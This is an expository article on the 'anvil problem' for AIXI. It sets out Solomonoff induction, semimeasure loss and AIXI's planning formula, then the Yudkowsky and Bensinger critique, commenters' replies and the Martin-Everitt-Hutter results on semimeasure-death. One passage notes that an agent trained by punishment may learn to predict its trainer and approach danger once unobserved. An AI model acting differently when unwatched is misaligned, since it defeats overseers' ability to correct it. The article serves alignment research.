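# The anvil problem for AIXI and Solomonoff-based agents: formal statements

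## AIXI, its hypotheses and its plan

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that starts in an unknown environment and has unlimited computation. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines two older theories: Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts data by weighing every computable explanation of them, and sequential decision theory, which chooses actions by looking ahead to their consequences. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a standard for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) justifies this use in the usual way, by noting that no agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones the most weight.

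The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI as a model of an agent in the physical world. Critics argue that because AIXI is outside the world it predicts, it has no hypothesis in which it ceases to exist, and so might drop an anvil on its own hardware without expecting harm. Defenders reply that the mathematics already contains something that functions as the agent's death. Both claims depend on what each of AIXI's hypotheses assigns probabilities to, and on what the planning formula assumes about later actions.

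### The cycle of action and percept

In each cycle $t = 1, 2, \ldots$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. The history before cycle $t$, written $h$, is the alternating sequence $a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$ for the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The true environment is $\mu$.

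*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its calculations that the other machine cannot access, so the environment can affect the agent only through percepts.

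AIXI is called a Cartesian agent because its model treats its own computation as outside the world and unaffected by it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that in this model the agent's actions respond to percepts, but its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing him. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the word "decoupled" for the same idea. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would itself be part of the world, and this mismatch with its model gives rise to the anvil problem.

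### Solomonoff induction

Leave actions aside for a moment and consider pure prediction: a sequence of symbols arrives, and the task is to give probabilities for the next one. Solomonoff's answer starts from a universal Turing machine $U$ that writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases. Feed it fair coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is

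$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. To predict, divide: the probability of symbol $a$ after $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

An equivalent form of $M$ carries over better to agents. It sums the predictions of all lower semicomputable hypotheses $\nu$, each weighted by $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$ (the length of the shortest program that specifies it). A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce better and better lower bounds that converge to its true value. The program need not compute how far its current bound is from that value.

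Simple hypotheses weigh more, which is Ockham's razor, and no hypothesis starts at zero. The reason to trust this scheme is a convergence theorem. Jan Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), derives it in a strong form: if the data come from any computable probability measure, $M$ arrives at the correct belief about every hypothesis. For a deterministic sequence the theorem even limits the number of mistakes. If a program of length $|p|$ generates the sequence, $M$ predicts wrongly at most about $1.4\,|p|$ times in all eternity, so a 1,000-bit program costs about 1,400 errors at worst. (A different choice of universal machine changes such bounds by a constant, and the constant can be large.)

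### Programs that stop writing

Some programs halt. Others run for ever and never write another symbol. Suppose a program writes 0110 and then goes into an endless loop. Its weight counts towards $M(0110)$, but it counts towards neither $M(01100)$ nor $M(01101)$, and so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of the string they continue. That makes $M$ a semimeasure. In general a semimeasure $\nu$ satisfies

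$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

for every string $x$, and gives the empty string at most probability 1. A measure, the ordinary sort of probability distribution, has equality in both places.

Excluding the defective programs would require deciding whether an arbitrary program keeps writing forever, which the undecidability of the halting problem rules out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that no algorithm can tell which programs compute probability measures, so the mixture has to include semimeasures as well. One can still define a filtered mixture that keeps only the programs that produce infinite strings. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that a program can approximate $M$ from below, whereas for some universal machines no program approximates the filtered mixture even in the limit.

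The shortfall has a name and a definition. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, the semimeasure loss is

$$L_\nu(h a_t) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t).$$

Suppose there are three possible percepts, and that after some history and action, $\nu$ gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05. These sum to 0.9, so the loss is 0.1. The loss is a function of the action as well as the history, so the same environment may have no loss after one action and a loss of 1 after another.

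Loss can also vary along a history. Wyeth and Hutter give a toy semimeasure over bits in which the first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and every later bit is a fair coin flip. The loss is 1/2 before the first bit and zero ever after. These values are conditional on reaching the string in question, as in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Wyeth and Hutter's own definition multiplies the conditional loss by the probability of reaching that string. Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as a probability of death, but the definition specifies only how much probability $\nu$ leaves unassigned.

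### From sequences to environments

Hutter turns a predictor into an agent's beliefs by letting each hypothesis take actions as input. A hypothesis $\nu$ assigns probability $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ to the environment producing percepts $e_1, \ldots, e_t$ when the agent's actions are $a_1, \ldots, a_t$. It assigns no probability to the actions, which are given as input and written to the right of the double bar.

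Such a hypothesis must be chronological, meaning that percepts do not depend on later actions. If two action sequences agree up to cycle $t$, the hypothesis must give the percepts up to cycle $t$ the same probabilities under both. Without this condition, the agent could not plan one cycle at a time, because the probability of the current percept could depend on actions it had not yet chosen.

AIXI's environments are percept-only hypotheses, which predict percepts given actions and contain no account of how the actions come about. Leike and Hutter state explicitly that, despite the bar, $\nu$ is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts that has been conditioned on the actions. For example, suppose there are two actions, each followed with certainty by the same percept $e$. Then $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ equals 1 for both actions, so its sum over actions is 2, whereas a probability distribution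 over whole histories must sum to 1.

The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

As percepts come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule. After history $h$ the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu(h) \;=\; w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})},$$

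where $e_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the percepts and actions before cycle $t$. Imagine only two environments, equally weighted. The agent acts and receives a percept to which one environment had given probability 0.9 and the other 0.3. The mixture's probability for that percept was 0.6, and the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture's own loss is the average of its members' losses under the current weights, so if the likelier environment now has no loss and the other has a loss of 0.4, then $\xi$ has a loss of 0.1.

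In this calculation, the action does not by itself change the weight of any hypothesis. The weights change only when the percept arrives, according to how probable each hypothesis made that percept given the action. An agent of this type therefore cannot learn anything about the world from the mere fact that it took an action, however odd the action.

The convergence result for sequences carries over to environments in a restricted form. If the true environment $\mu$ is a computable measure, the predictions of $\xi$ approach those of $\mu$ along the actions the agent takes. There is no such guarantee for off-policy histories, which contain actions that the agent's policy would not have chosen. An agent that never tries an action may therefore stay wrong about its effects indefinitely.

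### Value and planning

The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect. Let $\gamma_t$ be the discount, the weight given to reward in cycle $t$, with all the discounts adding up to a finite total. The recursive value function is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_t} \Big(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V_\nu^\pi(h a_t e_t)\Big)\, \nu(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h), \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

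The formula adds each possible next percept's reward to the value of continuing from there, then sums the results, weighted by the percepts' probabilities. The factor $\Gamma_t$ turns the sum into an average, so that a steady reward of 1 has value 1 when the percept probabilities sum to 1 at every step.

Martin and colleagues write $\Gamma_t$ as the sum of the discounts from 1 up to $t$, which looks like a slip. With $\gamma_k = 2^{-k}$, a constant reward of 1 would then have value 2 in the first cycle and 2/3 in the second. The sum has to run from $t$ onward, as it does in Leike and Hutter. The error doesn't affect their conclusions about which action is best, because the factor is the same for every action in a given cycle.

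Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment that illustrates how the recursion treats missing probability. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action, but each time the agent plays 2 there is a loss of 1/2. The discounts are again $2^{-t}$. Always playing 1 has value 1. Always playing 2 would have value 2 if no probability went missing, but the loss halves the chance of still receiving percepts every cycle, so the value is only 2/3. Because the recursion sums over percepts, lost probability contributes exactly zero without the environment having to specify a reward of zero.

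AIXI's plan is this recursion with the best action taken at every step. Written out, the action in cycle $t$ is the $a_t$ that maximises

$$\sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h a_t)\Big[\gamma_t r_t + \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \xi(e_{t+1} \mid h a_t e_t a_{t+1})\big[\gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \max_{a_{t+2}} \cdots \big]\Big].$$

Sums and maximisations alternate because the agent will have seen $e_t$ by the time it picks $a_{t+1}$, and can suit its choice to it. Hutter compares this in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) to minimax search in games, where one's own best move alternates with the opponent's; here an average over percepts stands in for the opponent. The nesting goes on to a last cycle if the agent has a fixed lifetime and otherwise without end. (An older, iterative formula puts the whole sum of rewards at the innermost level, which makes no difference for measures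 but can for semimeasures.)

### Where the agent itself appears

Nothing in these formulas refers to a computer, a memory or a body. The agent enters at just two points.

AIXI appears in each hypothesis $\nu$ as the actions to the right of the double bar. The hypothesis takes these actions as given and has no parameter for their source. For the same history and actions, $\nu$ therefore assigns the same probabilities to percepts whether $a_t$ came from a careful calculation, a hardware fault or someone else choosing it.

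The future maximisations also assume that in each later cycle AIXI will still be there to compare all the actions and pick the best one by the same standard. Suppose that opening a box pays nothing now, and that in the next cycle "take" pays 1 and "wait" pays 0. Ignoring discounts, the plan values opening the box at 1, because the inner maximisation will select "take". If something were about to replace the agent's decision procedure with a coin toss, opening the box would be worth only 1/2. The formula cannot represent that replacement directly, because the second "max" is part of the planning formula and an environment $\nu$ supplies only the probabilities of percepts. A hypothesis can still change which percepts follow which choices.

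The whole dispute is about how much these two facts establish. They show that none of AIXI's hypotheses directly represents AIXI's own computation stopping or changing. They leave open whether some hypothesis has the same effect on AIXI's behaviour as one that did.

### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

The planning formula works with any environment in place of $\xi$, and the resulting agents have different names. AIμ plans with the true environment $\mu$, which it knows from the start. AIξ plans with a Bayesian mixture over a countable class of environments, which may be small. AIXI is the AIξ whose class contains all lower semicomputable environments, with each environment $\nu$ weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

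Papers use these names differently. Hutter in 2003 treats AIξ and AIXI as the same thing, whereas Martin and colleagues separate them as above. They also let the $\mu$ of AIμ be a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter reserve the name AIμ for true measures and call the general case AINU. In their terms, AIXI is a kind of AINU but not a kind of AIμ, because the universal mixture is not a measure. A result about "AIμ" may therefore concern an agent in a world with semimeasure loss or in one without it, depending on the paper. AIXI is also, strictly speaking, a family of agents that differ in the universal machine that fixes the weights and in how they break ties between equally good actions.

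No version of AIXI is computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. Then one can write an environment $\mu$ that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives reward 1 in every cycle from the first departure onward. This $\mu$ is computable, so it has some positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture. In $\mu$, AIXI receives only zeros. Since it learns to predict the results of its own policy, the value it expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w_\mu$. But $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $w_\mu$, and under $\mu$ any departure earns reward 1 forever. Departing must then be worth at least $w_\mu$ to the agent, more than the supposedly optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

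An incomputable function can still belong to AIXI's hypothesis class if it is lower semicomputable, as the mixture $\xi$ is. AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable, because it settles on one definite action. If a program could supply rising lower bounds that converge to the probability of each action, one could run it until some action's bound passed one half. That would be the action AIXI takes, so the program would have computed an incomputable policy. Leike and Hutter's result for the recursive value function gives the closest thing to a working version. For any small margin, there is a policy whose value is within that margin of the best, and a program whose successive outputs eventually settle on that policy's action, though nothing signals when they have.

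The class therefore contains no worlds with a second AIXI, as Meulemans and colleagues point out. In such worlds AIXI lacks a grain of truth, the Bayesian condition that the process generating the history is among the agent's hypotheses. The interaction history also contains AIXI's own actions, which no lower semicomputable process generates. This does little harm to AIXI as Hutter defined it, since its hypotheses don't predict actions, but it is a serious obstacle to repairing AIXI by making its hypotheses predict them.

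## The case that AIXI cannot conceive of its own end

### Yudkowsky's remark

The anvil comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He brought it up on 15 March 2008 in the comments under his own post *Qualitatively Confused*, then on the blog Overcoming Bias and now on the forum LessWrong. The post is about the difference between a belief and what the belief is about, and has nothing to do with AIXI. But one commenter, apparently Sebastian Hagen, had remarked that with enough computing time one could build a working AI from AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most time $t$ per cycle, and acts on the one with the best performance it can prove.

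Yudkowsky replied that this common claim is false. His first reason was that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", to test some hypothesis that doing so brings reward. He said they would do this because neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. On this view, AIXI cannot even understand drugs, let alone suicide. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes a world where the agent always has a chance to recover its losses.

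That last point holds for some theorems about AIXI, but not for AIXI itself. Certain guarantees of good long-run performance require a world where the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent in any other world loses those guarantees, but AIXI's definition still allows it to run there.

The main point is easier to judge with numbers. Take an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 if it carries on as usual. It gives 1% of its weight to a hypothesis on which dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and 99% to hypotheses on which the drop changes nothing. The drop wastes one cycle, which carries a thousandth of the remaining discount weight. Dropping the anvil is then worth

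$$0.999 \times (0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5) \approx 0.504,$$

slightly more than carrying on, so the agent drops it. Now move the 99% to hypotheses on which nothing pays after the drop. The value falls to about 0.01 and the agent leaves the anvil alone. AIXI has no separate drive to explore, so "just to see what happens" has to mean something like the first case: the experiment looks cheap because the agent gives too little weight to hypotheses on which it is ruinous.

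Yudkowsky asserts in his comment that AIXI is in the first case, but he doesn't derive it. A later commenter in the same thread complained that nobody had argued the anvil problem rigorously. The commenter wrote that we can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it will destroy itself.

Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, which draws on a 2012 chapter he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, gives a different reason for the charge. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent will go on choosing the reward-maximising action up to its horizon, even if something has predictably destroyed or altered its implementation. This assumption is in the later maximisations of the planning formula, whereas Yudkowsky's "incapable of conceiving" sounds like a claim about hypotheses. An earlier wording of the entry also alleges milder behaviour, that AIXI "would not care" about an anvil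 about to fall on it, rather than that it would go and fetch one.

### Programs that print experiences

A series of three posts, ending with *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), makes the fullest version of the charge. In that last post, Rob Bensinger says he is channelling Yudkowsky's arguments and adding some of his own. The first post defines Cartesianism, and the second describes three symptoms of it in AIXI: expecting experience never to stop ("immortalism"), caring only about one's own inputs, and failing to see the point of upgrading one's own hardware. The third is a fictional dialogue in which Xia, a defender of AIXI, proposes one patch after another.

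The argument for immortalism starts from the form of AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs that take in actions and print percepts. Such a program may contain a detailed model of a laboratory, a robot and the chip inside the robot, including what a falling anvil does to the chip. According to Bensinger, the program cannot represent the fact that this chip is the thing now doing the reasoning. He told a commenter called Cyan that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which part of the world is oneself. So AIXI may predict that the anvil will crush the chip and still expect another percept, because its programs supply one.

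Bensinger thinks it is hard to say what the agent would expect to see after its destruction, and that this would depend on its past. An agent that has spent its life in one laboratory would probably expect to see more of the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view without the camera. Even an agent that had learned to value its motors might suppose it could move things without them. He compares this to people who accept that brain damage impairs the mind but also believe that destroying the brain completely sets the mind free.

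One of Xia's patches relies on AIXI's horizon. If the agent counts no reward after some fixed cycle, perhaps that cycle already works as its death. Bensinger answers that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, while an anvil can fall at any time before it. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis that predicts good rewards after a sure sign of imminent death, but someone would first have to list every camera image that counts as such a sign.

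A better fix is to let programs end. One could add a third symbol, 2, to the usual 0 and 1 and delete every program that prints a 0 or 1 after a 2, or simply admit programs that halt. Bensinger replies that this adds death to the hypothesis class without making AIXI expect it. A program needs extra bits to specify when to stop, and no past percept supports those bits. Suppose the shortest stopping program is ten bits longer than another program that prints the same percepts so far and then continues. The stopping program starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Since both have predicted every percept equally well, Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged, however long the agent lives.

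The strong form of immortalism is wrong as stated, because AIXI's mixture already includes, as semimeasures, programs that stop producing percepts. Cole Wyeth pointed this out in a comment under Bensinger's post and added that such a hypothesis could in some cases be the most plausible one. Bensinger is left with the claim about complexity and a remark he made to Cyan that a program that halts doesn't describe a world without AIXI in it, but is closer to a prediction that everything ends, AIXI included. The two are equivalent for an agent that cares only about its own rewards, so the distinction matters mainly to designers who want the agent to care about the world it leaves behind.

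The complexity claim is less secure than it looks. Cyan had the opposite intuition, that a program which models the whole physical world and has experience continue after the anvil needs extra bits to exempt the crushed chip from the ordinary rules. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI gives significant weight already singles out that piece of the world, because it has to output what arrives there. I think both are right, but about different parts of the program. The physics is shorter without an exemption, but some rule must turn the physics into percepts, and that rule has to produce either something or nothing once the sensor is gone. Which option is shorter depends on how the rule works and on the universal machine. Bensinger shows that some program that carries on is shorter than a given program that stops, but not that programs predicting a tolerable life after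 the anvil outweigh those predicting silence or a dead screen.

### Learning from other machines

Humans can learn that they are mortal by observing others. Bensinger explains that he sees other people die or suffer brain damage, takes himself to be the same sort of thing, and concludes that he can die too. AIXI can't reason this way about other AIXIs because its hypothesis class contains none, so two physically identical AIXIs could meet without either fully understanding the other. AIXItl is likewise too big for its own hypothesis class.

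A commenter called matheist questioned this last point. Another, cromulented, replied that an AIXI wouldn't learn about death by watching its twin's destruction, because machine B's destruction is just another percept for machine A and doesn't end A's stream. Matheist then offered a stronger version, in which several AIXItls share a room with mirrors and cameras, and each can read the others' streams of observations and rewards. In time, the simplest program that accounts for all the streams might be one that computes them all in the same way. If an anvil then fell on one machine and the others read the garbage that followed, they should learn to avoid anvils. Cromulented's point is true but doesn't defeat this version, which only requires generalising from B's stream to A's. Solomonoff induction generalises well when the shared pattern makes the program shorter.

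A case from itaibn0 is harder for Bensinger because it involves no twins. One AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which pool their data. Whenever something destroys a machine, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. It would surely learn this rule, which covers the last machine as well as the first. The commenter lmm objected that AIXI might learn all this and still not care, because it couldn't tell its own machines from helpful allies. But AIXI maximizes expected reward. If losing a machine has regularly meant losing reward, AIXI will take that loss into account when it plans, whether or not any of its hypotheses labels the machine "me".

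### Memories that nothing can corrupt

Bensinger makes a separate claim that holds up better against these objections. Xia proposes giving the agent a scanner that passes over its transistors and sends it a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. With enough of this data, the agent could learn exactly how its hardware behaves. Bensinger grants that the agent would predict the scanner's readings correctly. But he argues that it would still be certain that no damage to its body could corrupt its memories, because the equation always derives its future actions from an update on its current memories.

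Suppose a screen shows the agent a digit, and typing that digit in the next cycle earns a reward of 1. A magnet beside the memory will wipe the digit before then. The agent can push the magnet away first, but this lowers the reward to 0.9. A real machine that leaves the magnet alone has to guess among ten digits, for an expected reward of 0.1, so it should push. AIXI's formula instead assigns a value of 1 to leaving the magnet alone, because the next action in the formula is the best one given the whole history, which includes the digit. The value is still 1 under a hypothesis that predicts with certainty that the scanner will report a blank cell, because the cell's contents are just a percept and the formula doesn't take the history from the cell.

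This error comes from the planning formula, so it doesn't depend on which programs are in the mixture or how long they are. It is Fox's point applied to memory. The agent might still learn from repeated failures that magnets are associated with lost payments, if enough of its record survives to show the pattern.

Cyan objected that if an accurate way of reasoning about one's own hardware is a computer program, then it is in AIXI's hypothesis class by definition. Bensinger agreed that the class includes simulated experts on AIXI who could advise it to behave sensibly, but said such programs would not get a reasonable prior weight. This retreats from his earlier statement that the notion isn't in the hypothesis space. He did not need to retreat on memory, because even a hypothesis with all the weight does not change how AIXI maximises over later actions unless it changes the percepts that follow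 each action.

### Choosing from inside the world

Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) later restated the difficulty without the anvil, dividing it into a problem of induction and a problem of interaction. In the first, an agent must use its sensory data to infer the universe that contains and computes it. In the second, it must achieve goals in such a universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had formalised the corresponding problems for a reasoner outside the universe it reasons about.

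In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. For him the universe is a function, and he optimises by choosing the input that yields the most reward. Emmy is inside the environment she wants to optimise, so she has no function to feed inputs to, and her choice of action is another fact about the environment. Since she will take only one action, it isn't clear what it means to call that action better than the others.

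AIXI corresponds to Alexei, the agent in "Embedded Agency" that acts on its environment from outside. AIXI's hypotheses accept any action as input, which is why its formula can compare actions. Bensinger's objection was that AIXI lacks a belief about itself, but adding "this chip is you" to the hypotheses would not be enough to fix this. A hypothesis that computed the agent would also determine what the agent does, and the planner would then have to evaluate actions that, according to that hypothesis, never occur. Demski and Garrabrant's version implies that an agent with a belief about itself would also need a different account of choice.

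### The specialists' replies and Bensinger's answer

Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's posts. One, who wrote a full reply, disagreed that the end of percepts matters as much as Bensinger claims. This researcher saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving the same observation for ever (such as "black" or "nothing") with a fixed reward, which could be the worst possible or a neutral one. AIXI considers all the computable options of this kind, the researcher argued, and calling some of them death is a little arbitrary.

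The specialist is right about the arithmetic of planning. In the anvil example above, the value of the drop fell to 0.01 once there was no reward afterwards, and it makes no difference whether the percepts stop or a black screen gives zero reward in every cycle. AIXI can therefore avoid the anvil without a concept of death, provided it puts enough weight on some hypothesis that predicts the same rewards. But the specialist's choice of fixed reward matters more than the reply implies. If the black screen gave a "neutral" reward of 0.6, an agent used to 0.5 would prefer it.

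The specialist's other main reply was that AIXI may well not know an anvil is dangerous before dropping it, but the same is true of any learner, including humans, and has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. No agent fully understands its own workings, but humans can learn how their observations and rewards depend on what came before, and AIXI does the same. It also explores no more than is strictly rational, so teaching it caution might be easier than teaching a teenager. Wyeth reported, with some hedging, that Hutter holds a similar view. On this account, the problem won't matter in practice because an agent with a camera will watch its own hand at work and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

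In the dialogue and his replies to other commenters, Bensinger answers the claim that every learner starts out ignorant by separating two sources of error. An agent can go wrong because its data are few or unrepresentative, or because its prior is biased. Criticising AIXI for lacking data would be trivial, since nobody can build an agent that already has all the data. But AIXI counts as an ideal only if its prior is unbiased, and he holds that its prior is biased against the truth about its own hardware. A toddler who has never seen anything dangerous can grow out of the mistake, but Bensinger expects AIXI to keep making it even with unlimited computing power and any amount of representative data. He also thinks training by reward doesn't remove the bias, because an agent punished for approaching a cliff learns to predict when the trainer will press the button, and may approach the edge once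 the trainer has gone.

He uses the complexity argument against the black screen too, with an analogy. If you kept getting burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast this morning, he asks, how probable should you find it that the universe will cease to exist if you try once more? He says Solomonoff induction treats death in much the same way. The analogy fits a complete end of all percepts better than it fits the specialist's proposal. Robots have cameras that fail and batteries that run flat, and an agent that has been through a few blackouts has good reason to predict another when something heavy is about to land on its camera. It is less clear that the agent would predict a permanent blackout with no further rewards, since every blackout it remembers ended.

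Cyan continued the comparison with children, saying that his own would have come to harm long ago without parents watching over them. Bensinger accepted this, and said that the right architecture might be necessary but not sufficient for reasoning about changes to oneself. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

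## The case that AIXI already has hypotheses about its death

Two years after Bensinger's last post, Martin and colleagues, including Hutter, argued that AIXI has hypotheses about its own death from the first cycle, because any environment with semimeasure loss is such a hypothesis. The planning formula also gives death a definite value, so no designer has to specify one.

The mathematics behind this claim predates it. In 2015, Leike and Hutter informally described missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. They noted that their proofs didn't rely on this interpretation, and they declined to debate whether a real environment might end. Martin and colleagues later considered the same event from the agent's side, as its death.

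### No percept, no next action

A policy acts only on the empty history or on a history that ends in a percept. If the agent sends $a_t$ in cycle $t$ and the environment never returns $e_t$, the policy has no valid input for the next cycle. It therefore produces no $a_{t+1}$, and the interaction ends permanently.

Martin and colleagues call this event semimeasure-death. An agent dies at time $t$ in the true environment $\mu$ if, after history $h$ and action $a_t$, $\mu$ produces no percept $e_t$. The probability of dying at that point is the semimeasure loss $L_\mu(h a_t)$.

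The losses can follow any pattern. For example, to give an agent a 10% chance of dying in cycle 1, no chance in cycle 2 and a 50% chance in cycle 3, we can take any ordinary probability measure over percepts and multiply its probabilities by 0.9 in cycle 1, by 1 in cycle 2 and by 0.5 in cycle 3. Since this works for any measure, infinitely many semimeasures share this pattern.

The definition doesn't mention a body or a computer. In the slides for their conference talk, *Death & Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) call it subjective. They say they chose a subjective definition because death is difficult to define objectively even for biological organisms, and because they wanted to understand how the agent itself would reason about dying.

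### The same percept for ever

Martin and colleagues also give a second definition of death and ask when it agrees with the first. The second definition resembles the endless black screen that a specialist had proposed to Bensinger.

In a model with explicit states, one could simply add a state that no action leads out of. Environments in AIXI's setting have histories instead of states, so the definition has to use a percept. Let $e^d$ be a death-percept, made up of an observation $o^d$ and a reward $r^d$. The agent is in a death-state at time $t$ if, for every later time $t' \ge t$ and whatever actions it takes,

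$$\mu(e^d \mid h\, a_t e^d \ldots a_{t'-1} e^d\, a_{t'}) = 1.$$

The agent dies at time $t$ if it is in the death-state at $t$ but was not at $t-1$. Nothing it sees or does will get it out, so the choice of $o^d$ makes no difference. It receives the reward $r^d$ in every cycle from then on, so the value of $r^d$ matters a great deal.

An environment with a death-state could also have semimeasure loss somewhere else, which would leave the agent with two ways to die. To show that these are really one, the authors take an arbitrary environment $\mu$ and build a partner $\mu'$ for it:

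1. Add a new percept $e^d$ to the set of possible percepts.
2. Set its reward $r^d$ to 0.
3. As long as $e^d$ has not occurred, give every old percept the same probability as in $\mu$.
4. Give $e^d$ whatever probability is left over, which is $L_\mu(h a_t)$.
5. Once $e^d$ has occurred, give it probability 1 in every later cycle.

The environment from earlier had three percepts with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05, and a loss of 0.1. Its partner $\mu'$ adds a fourth percept with probability 0.1. The probabilities then sum to 1, as they do after every other history, so $\mu'$ is a proper measure and semimeasure-death can't happen in it.

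The death-percept has to be new. If an ordinary black frame served as $e^d$, the fifth step would turn every brief camera fault in $\mu$ into a permanent one in $\mu'$. An agent that had a 0.1 chance of receiving its first $e^d$ in cycle $t$, and received it, is strictly in the death-state only from $t+1$, because the definition requires a probability of 1. This delay does not affect any reward.

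### Why the two deaths have the same value

Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues is that every policy $\pi$ has the same value in $\mu$ as in $\mu'$, after any history $h$ that $\mu$ can produce. The proof starts from the value function written out as one long sum instead of a recursion:

$$V^\pi_{\mu'}(h) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_{t:k}} \mu'(e_{t:k} \mid h a_{t:k})\, r_k.$$

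For each future cycle $k$, the inner sum runs over every possible percept string from now until cycle $k$. We can split these strings into those that contain $e^d$ and those that don't.

A string without $e^d$ has the same probability in both environments, because $\mu'$ copied the probability of every percept along it. A string that contains $e^d$ must have $e^d$ in every place after the first, or else its probability is 0. So if it has any probability at all, it ends in $e^d$, its last reward $r_k$ is 0, and it adds nothing to the sum. What remains is the sum for $\mu$:

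$$V^\pi_{\mu'}(h) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e_{t:k} \text{ without } e^d} \mu(e_{t:k} \mid h a_{t:k})\, r_k = V^\pi_\mu(h).$$

(Strictly, $\pi$ has no instructions for histories that contain $e^d$. One can add any instructions at all, since actions in the death-state change nothing.)

Suppose the three old percepts in the example carry rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, half of the remaining discount weight falls on the present cycle, and the future has value 0.8 after any of the three. The expected present reward is 0.725 and the chance of having a future is 0.9, so the value is $0.5 \times 0.725 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.7225$. The partner environment adds a fourth term, $0.1 \times 0$, which leaves the value unchanged. If the death-percept carried a reward of 0.6 per cycle instead of 0, the value would be 0.7825, and with a reward of $-1$ it would be 0.6225.

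Wyeth and Hutter explain the equivalence in terms of reward. When percepts end, the agent keeps the discounted rewards it has collected so far and receives no more.

The theorem concerns a known environment $\mu$, but its proof doesn't use the fact that $\mu$ is the true environment, so it holds for any semimeasure, including the mixture $\xi$. AIXI therefore plans as if each action had probability $L_\xi(h a_t)$ of moving it permanently to a state with zero reward, even though the partner of $\xi$ is not among its hypotheses. The partner is a proper measure, and Leike and Hutter note that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. If the partner were among the hypotheses, it would be computable, but then $\xi$ would be computable too, and it is not.

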